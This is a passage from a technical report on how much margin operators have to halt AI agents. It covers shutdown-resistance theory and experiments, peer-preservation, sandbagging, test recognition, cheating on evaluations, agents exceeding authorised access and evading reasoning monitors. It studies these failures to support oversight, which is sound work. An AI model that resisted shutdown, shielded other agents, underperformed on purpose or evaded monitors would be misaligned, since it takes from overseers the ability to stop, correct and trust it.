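The software must therefore also limit the bank angle. A limit of 45 degrees leaves 1.7 metres per second for gusts. That figure is the same whether the model is weak, brilliant or taken over by an attacker, provided it cannot change the software.

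Engineers have flown a layer of this kind on an F-16 fighter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, changing the pilot's commands as little as possible and only when they were unsafe. The method uses control barrier functions. In the simplest version, an engineer picks a quantity h that is positive while the aircraft is safe, such as its height above a minimum altitude, and requires that

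dh/dt ≥ −αh.

With α at 0.2 per second, an aircraft 100 metres above the minimum may descend at up to 20 metres per second, but at 20 metres above it the limit is 4 metres per second. The layer is meant for both human and AI operators, but a human flew these tests, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform against a model that probes for gaps.

A limit also protects only against the harm it was built for. Preventing a drone from stalling, for example, doesn't prevent it from filming the wrong house. The bank could enforce a cap of 20 pending instructions for the invoice agent. Demand could then never exceed 20, however many copies the harness started, and one clerk could cancel all the pending instructions.

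### Failures that the system does not choose

A control rod may jam, but not in order to keep the reactor running. Engineers can therefore calculate the shutdown margin by assuming that the most effective rod fails and the others drop. If an AI system can affect its own stopping equipment, several parts may fail together, and they may fail because someone is trying to use them.

The usual reason to expect an AI system to resist being halted is that a system with a goal can generally achieve more of it by staying on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) compares two kinds of agent. MuZero, a game-playing system built by DeepMind, has no information about being switched off and no way to prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on people. If an agent has a goal, knows about its off switch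 and can interfere with it, whether it stops also depends on what it wants, which is Thornley's shorthand for how it acts.

Thornley gives the agent three options. It can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent expects a 30 percent chance of a press if it leaves the button alone and 10 percent if it interferes. By its own measure, carrying on is worth 100 and being shut down is worth 40. Interfering then gains it

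(0.30 − 0.10) × (100 − 40) = 12,

so it would interfere at any cost below 12. If being shut down were worth more to it than carrying on, it would try to bring about a press instead. The incentive disappears only if the agent has no preference between the two outcomes.

Thornley's theorems are more general and do not require numerical values. The first links preferences to actions, as in the example. The second suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other. The third shows that more patient agents, which give more weight to the future, will sacrifice more now to influence whether someone presses the button later. This is awkward for developers, because an agent needs patience to carry out a long project.

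Uncertainty can give an agent a reason to accept the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it is considering an action that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and lets the person decide, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, where U is the action's value to the person,

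E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

so a robot of this kind never loses by leaving the decision to someone who always chooses correctly.

The result weakens when the robot is confident or the person makes mistakes. A robot certain that its action is worth 10 gains nothing by asking. If it also expects the person to block good actions one time in ten, asking is worth only 9, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch. Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) adds that an AI agent might not value learning what people prefer, or might not be certain to learn it correctly.

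Training can also teach an agent to avoid interruptions without any planning, a problem that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). For example, a warehouse robot might earn 10 points for fetching a box from outside and 6 for sorting one indoors. Staff call it back from half of its trips because of rain, and those trips earn nothing. A learning method that averages the actual results values a trip at 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A method that values each situation by the best action available there, whatever the staff then make the robot do, still values the trip at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard method of the second type, is safely interruptible in their sense, and showed how to modify a method of the first type to make it so. Their proof covers what an agent learns from being interrupted, so it doesn't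 apply to an agent that has read about off switches and plans around one.

David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown needs more assumptions than its proponents usually state. An agent may have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that can outweigh the advantage of staying on. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the food it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Thornley's first theorem assumes that the agent does not intrinsically care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, but an agent that respects requests probably would care.

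Thorstad disputes the claim that it is hard to build competent agents that will shut down when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations. A specification writer can accept most of his argument and still include resistance in the worst case, because resistance only has to be a credible possibility to be included. The experiments are more direct evidence about whether it is credible.

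### What the shutdown experiments measured

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, and they counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

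When the researchers explicitly told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 percent when they added that this applied even if it interfered with the task, and to 2 percent when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

*Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication by BlueDot, broadly agrees with one of these measurements. It reports that o4-mini, another OpenAI model, resisted shutdown in about 15 percent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent of 1,000 runs in Palisade's test. The uncertainty ranges overlap.

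The rates are less clear evidence of self-preservation. A model told to finish a set of problems and then warned of a shutdown has two conflicting instructions, and it may be following the first. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, conclude that the set-up has too many confounding factors to be compelling evidence either way. In the three models they tested, Thorstad reports, resistance disappeared once the instructions explained how to allow the shutdown. It also disappeared when the models learned that the purpose was to wipe them and install a more capable replacement, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive.

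*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a September 2026 study by Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff, removed the conflict by giving the agents no task to finish. It tested whether AI agents would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. The Financial Express reports that across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3 percent of multi-agent runs and 8.4 percent of control runs. Interference was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. Explicitly prohibiting interference reduced it but did not eliminate it.

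Interference also depended heavily on the circumstances. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers asked the agents only to explore their environment. Giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated interference, and presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably. Agents also interfered less when they were unfamiliar with the agent due for shutdown. Most commercial agents have tasks, so 38.3 percent is probably too high an estimate for them. But interference rose again when the agent's task itself triggered the shutdown, which is roughly the position of an agent that a company uses to halt others.

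*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports similar behaviour in models that were told only about past interactions with another model. Without any instruction to do so, they protected the other model from shutdown at rates of up to 99 percent. They protected cooperative models more often, but also protected models they recognised as uncooperative. This matters because many companies are starting to use one agent to supervise another, as Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) notes. The findings also weaken a suggestion in the Understanding AI review that people could turn to other AI models for help against a rogue one. People might still do so, but they could not assume that the help would be reliable.

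These rates measure how often models interfered with a mechanism that researchers had placed within their reach, not the probability that a real shutdown would fail. An operator who can cut power or revoke credentials from a separate system may succeed whatever the model does, so subtracting 38.3 percent from the invoice company's stopping capacity would be a mistake. The experiments do support calculating that capacity without counting on the model's cooperation.

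### Giving the system a reason to stop

Some researchers try to remove an AI system's incentive to resist being halted. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In simple grid games, these agents chose the length of a run more or less at random and then collected nearly as many coins as that length allowed. Thorstad objects that this can greatly reduce an agent's average reward. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5, while an agent that always picks the long run gets 100.

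Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down and which does useful work only when it cannot achieve that. The developer places it inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the developer is enough to escape it and reach a shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as the developer can make it. To guard against unrestricted internet access, for example, the developer could create a public web page that shuts the system down after a single visit, and tell the system about it. The system therefore keeps working unless it is dangerously capable, in which case it shuts itself down, much as a safety valve opens at a set pressure.

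Conitzer sketches a proof that, under certain assumptions, developers would never create a dangerous system this way. In a simplified example, a single number measures capability, systems can escape the inner sandbox at 50, and they become dangerous at 70. If a developer tries systems at 45, 60 and 75 in turn, the second will shut itself down and the developer can cancel the third. Going straight from 45 to 75 would give the developer no such warning.

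The proof needs four conditions:

- every dangerous ability must be preceded by a lesser one that is enough to escape the inner sandbox;
- developers must finish testing a system in that gap before they try a stronger one;
- that system must escape and press the button immediately;
- people must then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and presents them mainly to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability when they design the inner sandbox. A system might delay its shutdown, perhaps to change the world in ways that improve its chances of success. People who want the work done may strengthen the inner sandbox each time the system escapes. They may also come to depend on a system that stays in place for years and then finds a way to shut itself down. He therefore prefers escape puzzles that a system either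 solves immediately or never solves.

The scheme is attractive partly because it does not rely entirely on human judgement. People ordering a shutdown must recognise that it is needed and be willing to give up the system's benefits. But the scheme depends on the system pursuing the goal it was given, so it cannot count towards worst-case capacity. Conitzer intends it as an addition to other safeguards, and a specification could treat it the same way.

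### Margins against an opponent

A margin can allow for deliberate interference, as it does in site protection. An AI agent starts inside the system with legitimate access, so it resembles a disloyal employee more than an intruder. This changes the rule for removing components.

Suppose the invoice company needs to cancel 70 instructions. In the time available, its clerks can cancel 40, an automatic program 60, and a supervising AI agent 50. The reactor rule removes the largest contribution and leaves 90, so the margin is 20. But if the program and the supervising agent both run on a server that the invoice agent can administer, the company should remove both from the total. That leaves only the clerks' 40, and the margin is −30. Moving the program to a server that the invoice agent cannot reach would restore its 60 and raise the margin to 30.

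The comparison is weaker for the attacker's abilities. A state can base its design basis threat on what it knows about human attackers, including how many might come and what they might carry. There is no comparable experience of what a new model might find in a company's network. Sorting stop routes by the agent's permissions avoids having to estimate its skill, but only if the agent cannot exceed those permissions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went beyond their intended access.

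### A hazard that stays in one place

An installer measures the distance from a light curtain to a press that is bolted to the floor, whereas an AI agent can start work on other machines. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online. A margin calculated for one server would not cover such actions.

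If the number of copies can grow, the margin also depends on how soon someone notices. Suppose copies double every half hour and staff can end 10 in the same time. Starting from 8 copies, there are 6 after the first half hour, 2 after the second and none after the third. Starting from 12, there are 14, then 18, then 26. The balance point is 10 copies, and a half-hour delay can push the number past it even if staff work just as fast. The arithmetic resembles that of a reactor just below or just above k = 1.

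The harness may run almost anywhere, but the most capable models need large servers, and most harnesses reach them through a provider's account. If the provider closes that account, every copy of the harness loses the model at once, however many there are. This doesn't help if the harness can switch to another provider, as Nguyen warned, or if someone is running published or stolen weights. For an ordinary commercial agent, the specification can list the machines and accounts the agent can reach and state that the calculated margin applies only while it can reach no others.

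### A worst case that can be tested

Operators can withdraw a reactor's most effective control rod and check that the core stays subcritical, but an AI developer has no equally direct way to produce a model's worst behaviour. The model may recognise that it is in a test, and a realistic test may itself cause harm, as the incident at Hugging Face did. Thorstad points out that Schlatter and colleagues did not study a task in which continuing would do significant harm, so their results give little evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high.

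Researchers disagree about how far behaviour in tests carries over to new situations. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. Some of these sets may make shutdown the best choice in a new situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives another set that fits the training equally well but makes shutdown a poor choice for a patient agent. If there are ten such states, there are ten sets that make shutdown a poor choice for every set that favours it.

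Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because current models learn general lessons from their training. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes, he argues, is unlikely to steal an albino one. His objection is persuasive against the theorem, but it doesn't make untested situations safe to ignore. In the Palisade experiment, a more forceful instruction reduced Grok 4's resistance from 67 percent to 2 percent, so a test under one set of instructions can be a poor guide to behaviour under another.

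Even a perfect record in tests leaves some uncertainty. If a model interferes in none of 100 independent runs, its true rate under those conditions could still be about 3 percent, since a model with that rate has a (1 − 0.03)<sup>100</sup>, or roughly 5 percent, chance of producing 100 clean runs. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 clean runs, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested.

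Reactor operators measure control rods and response times separately and use physics to combine the results, rather than staging their worst accident. An AI operator can likewise test the stopping equipment without a dangerous model. The invoice company could have a simple script fill a copy of the payment queue to the bank's cap, then time its staff as they clear it at night with one clerk away. This drill measures capacity under the greatest demand the cap allows. It doesn't show whether the agent would interfere, so the clerks' access and the bank's cap have to be outside the agent's control.

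## Finding the most capable configuration

The drill with a full payment queue works because the bank's cap sets the maximum demand in advance. Without such a limit, the specification writer has to find out which configuration would be hardest to stop. The harness, tools, permissions, computing budget, safeguards and number of cooperating copies can all vary. Even with only three options for each of these six, there are 3⁶, or 729, combinations, so nobody is likely to test them all. The figures for the invoice agent are again invented.

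### Settings that depend on each other

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an AI system's affordances (the resources and opportunities around it) from its permissions (what it may do with them). For example, the invoice agent might be able to open the bank's form for adding a payee but have no permission to submit it. Neither access to the form nor permission to submit it adds to stopping demand on its own, but an agent with both can pay anybody.

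The effects of other settings multiply. One copy of the agent has at most 25 instructions pending, and four copies have at most 100. If a faster harness lets a single copy reach 50, four fast copies could have 200 pending. Adding the two separate increases to the original figure would give only 25 + 25 + 75 = 125. A cap can make the combined effect smaller than the sum. If the bank accepts no more than 60 instructions at a time, four copies reach 60 with either harness.

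In real test results, too, the effects of separate settings don't simply add together. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports GPT-6 Astra's scores under two harnesses, both published on the day the model launched in September 2026. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Reasoning effort sets how much computing the model spends on thinking.

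| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from none to maximum adds 27.5 points. Changing the harness while leaving effort at none adds 61.5. Together these gains would bring the score to 124.2 percent, but the actual score with both changes is 98.6 percent, partly because scores cannot exceed 100. The best effort setting also differs between the harnesses, although the 1.3-point gap under the adapter may be noise. Under the standard harness, low effort scored worse than none, so raising a setting does not always make a system more capable.

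The score also doesn't measure time to harm, which a control margin requires. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster. Suppose a test with a plain harness puts the time to harm at 40 minutes and a halt takes 15 minutes, so the margin is 25 minutes. If a better harness speeds up the agent by the same factor, the harm arrives after about 11 minutes and the margin is −4 minutes. The speedup on puzzle games may not carry over to other work, but a writer who compared only scores would miss it.

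A tester can shorten the search by choosing one harm and starting with all six settings at their most permissive values. The tester measures the time to harm, then repeats the test with each setting lowered alone and with each pair lowered together. That takes 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 tests. If lowering one or two settings makes the harm arrive sooner, the starting point was not the worst case, and the search continues from the new configuration. This shortcut is not an established procedure, and it can miss an effect that needs three settings to change together.

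### How wide to draw the envelope

The writer also has to decide which configurations count as reachable. Together, these form the envelope. No AI standard appears to define one, so this report provisionally uses the four boundaries below.

| Envelope | Worst case for the invoice agent | Pending instructions |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | Four copies with 25 each | 100 |
| Any the operator could switch on | Four copies in a faster mode, with 40 each | 160 |
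| Any an insider or thief could build | Ten copies in the faster mode | 400 |
| Any the system could assemble itself | As deployed, or ten fast copies if the agent can edit the harness's settings | 100 or 400 |

The deployed configuration is the easiest to defend with evidence, because testers can run exactly what the customer runs. But the test results apply only until somebody changes a setting.

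Reaching the second boundary takes no skill or malice. A manager might turn on the faster mode just because the month is busy. For a company that develops models, this envelope can include systems the public has never seen. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the data included scores for three internal models that were better than any public one.

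Safeguards that the operator can turn off are also part of the configuration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, of whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its production safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, but the developer reported this from a single test, so it can't justify leaving out configurations without safeguards.

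The argument for the third boundary is that someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and choose the harness. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol using both the final model and a "railfree" version it was given, presumably one with fewer restrictions, which is closer to what a thief might have. Outsiders can also improve a harness without changing the weights. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness built by the chip maker Nvidia.

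The operator's stop routes don't reach copies that other people run, so a larger estimate of demand would not help against a thief with private hardware. Protection against theft therefore belongs in the security plan. But the envelope should include what an employee could build by misusing the company's own servers, because the company can still cut that employee off.

The fourth boundary matters because agents can extend their own capabilities. When GPT-6 Astra had a restricted environment for running code during the ARC-AGI-3 games, it wrote its own route-finding programs and planners. ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out of that environment. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more tools and permissions. Copies of an agent may also start cooperating, as some of the roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents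 did in the July 2026 incident. The writer can start by listing which settings the agent can edit, which programs it can start, and whom it can ask for more access, without having to guess how inventive it might be.

Engineers face a similar choice when they set a design basis, the nuclear industry's term for the worst-case environmental challenges that a system has to withstand (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*). Somebody has to choose which challenges to include, as with the design basis threat at a guarded site. An AI envelope differs in that it also describes what the system itself may become, whereas a design basis mainly describes what the surroundings may do to a plant. The developer of a general-purpose model also does not know where its customers will use it, so a sensible division is for the developer to report what the model can do with the best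 harness it has found, and for the operator to work out the effect of the tools, permissions and copies.

Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation suggests that this choice deserves at least as much care as the testing. They attribute accidents of modern aircraft to flawed safety requirements, and say that none has resulted from a failure to check that the system met them. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. They also criticise the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which consider worst cases without explaining how they were chosen. An AI specification should give a reason for each configuration it leaves out.

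The second envelope is a reasonable minimum, because an operator can reach all of it without breaking a rule. The writer should add to it whatever an insider or the agent could build with their existing access. Removing access may be easier than covering what it makes possible. If the agent can't edit the harness's settings and no single employee can raise the copy limit, demand falls from 400 to 160. The bank's cap of 20 would also lower demand in every row of the table.

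### When testers get too little out of a model

Under-elicitation means that a test brings out less ability than the model has, and the gap can be large. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that better prompts, tools and harnesses could improve results as much as a several-fold increase in training computation would.

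GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and summarize older moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

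OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra show the same pattern. The two organisations mostly differ over what the test is for. ARC Prize wants to compare models under equal conditions, so it gives them all the same simple harness. A specification writer wants to know how much one model might do, so the higher figure is the relevant one, though even that may be too low. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize results from November in which the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness and 100.0 percent with the adapter.

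Testers can't measure how much higher the score would be with the best possible harness, because they don't know what that harness is. But they can record how much effort they put in and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If each of the last three changes to the harness raised the score, the testers stopped too early to call the result an upper estimate.

### Models that hold back or recognise a test

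A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose after reading that a high score could prevent its deployment.

Repeating the test doesn't correct this kind of error. Suppose a model could complete 80 percent of a set of tasks but deliberately fails half of the ones it could complete. Testers see a success rate of 40 percent. After 1,000 runs, their margin of error is about three percentage points, so they are confident in a figure that is half the rate the model could achieve.

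Test recognition can distort results even when a model does not hold back its skill. Suppose an agent uses an unauthorised route in half the cases where it believes the work is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see it use the route in only 5 percent of runs and may leave the route out of the worst case.

The 2026 evidence suggests that recognition of tests is becoming more common. METR observed substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its safety report, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. thezvi expects future versions always to recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. Awareness does not prove that a model held back, but OpenAI's report also shows a slight fall in some biology scores,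 and thezvi raises sandbagging as one possible explanation.

Testers can look for signs that a model is holding back, such as failing easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, or scoring differently when the instructions mention deployment. Reading the model's written reasoning may also help. METR, which had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, found it reassuring that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, since OpenAI could then detect them. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it could have learned to hide them. Reading the reasoning may already be becoming less reliable, as OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

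All of these errors make demand look too small. An agent's success on a test shows that it can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. To exclude an action, the writer therefore needs a reason other than a failed test, such as a missing permission that the agent has no way to obtain.

### Turning a score into an upper estimate

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of what AI agents can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Because the horizon measures difficulty, it can help the writer decide which harmful tasks are feasible. It can't serve as the time to harm, because an agent with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in 20 minutes. Someone must then measure how fast the agent carries out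 the feasible tasks.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on a scoring decision. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
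| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring legitimate work. But when measuring stopping demand, a harmful result counts even if the agent reached it by a forbidden route. A bug that exists only in the test won't help the agent elsewhere, so the writer should review the cheating attempts and count as successes only those that could also work on the operator's system.

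Success half the time is also too high a bar for a worst case. METR's method assumes that the chance of success falls along a smooth curve as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>),

where b sets how steeply the curve falls. The 2025 paper found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. That makes b = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. On the same curve, a task five times longer than the horizon has a 20 percent chance of success, and one 30 times longer has about 5 percent. Ten independent attempts at the first of these would produce at least one success 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89 percent, of the time. An agent with a large computing budget can make those attempts if failure has no consequences.

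Such extrapolation is rough, because the curve may have a different shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A rule such as "double the measured horizon" therefore adds more protection at some lengths than at others.

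The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 3 hours and an upper confidence limit of 6 would then have an upper estimate of about 14 hours. This estimate deliberately combines pessimistic assumptions, and the writer should show each step so that a reviewer can dispute it.

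The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, using the lowest of METR's three estimates, gives 40 × 2.3 = 92 hours. That figure should not go into a specification, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks these results. A more accurate entry would be "may exceed 16 hours; no upper limit established", followed by the harness, the computing budget, the state of the safeguards and the treatment of cheating.

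Some critics think time horizons already overstate what AI can do at work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October its agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those taking four to eight. The rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some kinds of code.

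These figures are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of office productivity. They are weaker evidence about dangerous actions, many of which have a clear result, such as whether a bank accepts a payment or a password works. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes progress as strongest where a computer can check success. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. A writer could reasonably use a lower estimate for a harm that depends on months of sound judgement, but not for one that an agent can attempt and check automatically.

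### When the test has reached its ceiling

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100.0. That difference is almost useless for measuring how much more the newer model can do. Their scores are further apart with the standard harness, at 62.7 and 70.3, but that harness handicaps both models, so it can't show the upper limit of either.

The first remedy is a harder test. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and changed its testing software. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and that for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 percent, although neither model had changed. By February, METR (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that models were close to completing all its tasks. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment,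 Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

While evaluators prepare a harder test, they can use other evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on OpenAI's results from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. METR (2025) also lists real-world effects and information from companies among the evidence for its risk assessments. Such evidence supports a best estimate but is less useful for setting an upper limit, because a new model can depart from the trend and the developer decides which results to share.

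If no test can establish a limit, the writer should assume that the agent can do the task and work out how fast the equipment would let the agent do it. Suppose the bank's interface accepts one instruction every two seconds and two clerks can cancel at most 40. However capable the agent is, it can submit at most 300 instructions in the ten minutes that a halt takes, but that is far more than the clerks can cancel. Slowing the interface to one instruction every 30 seconds would reduce the number to 20. If the bank can't enforce such a limit, the company should withdraw the agent's permission to release payments.

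## Allowing for changes made during operation

An estimate of stopping demand describes the system as it was on the day of the test. Suppose the invoice company tests its agent in January and finds the margin adequate. By June the provider has replaced the model with a newer version, an employee has connected the agent to the company's email, and the agent has filled its memory with notes on past payments. One of the two clerks who could cancel instructions has moved to another department. The January result no longer describes the system in use, even though nothing has broken.

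### Who makes a change and what it alters

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, sorts changes by the layer they affect: the model, the system around it (such as its tools and prompts), the safeguards, or the organisation, including who oversees the system. Who makes the change also matters for a control margin, because it affects whether the operator hears about it. The table below is an unpublished working classification.

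| Modification | Usually made by | How it may raise demand | How it may lower capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Model provider | Works faster, finds new routes | Alarms suit the old version's behaviour |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Provider or operator | Improves a skill that testers had ruled out | Alarms suit the old behaviour |
| New tool or permission | Operator's staff | Adds a kind of harm | May give access to the stopping equipment |
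| Accumulated memory | The agent | Keeps workarounds from earlier tasks | Staff must also clear stored plans before a restart |
| Connection to another agent | Operator or another company | Work continues elsewhere | A halt needs another party's help |
| Code the system writes | The agent | Speeds up the harness or starts more copies | May alter the stopping software or the logs |

In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system, and the system's accuracy changes significantly although the employer has done nothing. In another, the employer's staff use a settings page to lower the score a candidate needs to be shortlisted. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same, so a specification that tracked only software releases would not cover it.

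Changes to one AI system can also affect another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the provider recalibrates the ratings, the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. An operator whose agent depends on other agents therefore also needs to be told when those agents change.

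Repairs to an AI system also count as changes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists a new system prompt (the model's standing instructions), a replacement model and new safeguards among the ways to control a system that misbehaves. Staff in a hurry may make these changes without testing them.

### Changes that reduce the capacity to stop

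Suppose the company can cancel 100 instructions in the time available and demand is 60, which leaves a margin of 40. The margin would fall to 20 if a faster model raised demand to 80, or if a clerk who handles 20 instructions left. Testing the model can reveal only the first of these changes.

Growing dependence on the system also reduces capacity, because staff become slower to call a halt. Barrett and colleagues attribute this reluctance to lost revenue, disrupted services and the reputations people have staked on the project. Suppose a halt at first leaves 20 minutes to spare before the bank releases a payment. A year later, only the system pays the company's suppliers, and the finance director spends 15 minutes looking for an alternative before she approves a halt. The margin is now 5 minutes, although the software and the clerks have not changed.

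An AI system may also write or edit the software that people would use to stop it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. That caveat matters less for oversight, because reviewers have to read the lines, useful or not. The company says human review has become a bottleneck. If a team can review 100 changes a week, a rise from 80 changes to 640 would take it from reading everything to reading about 16 percent.

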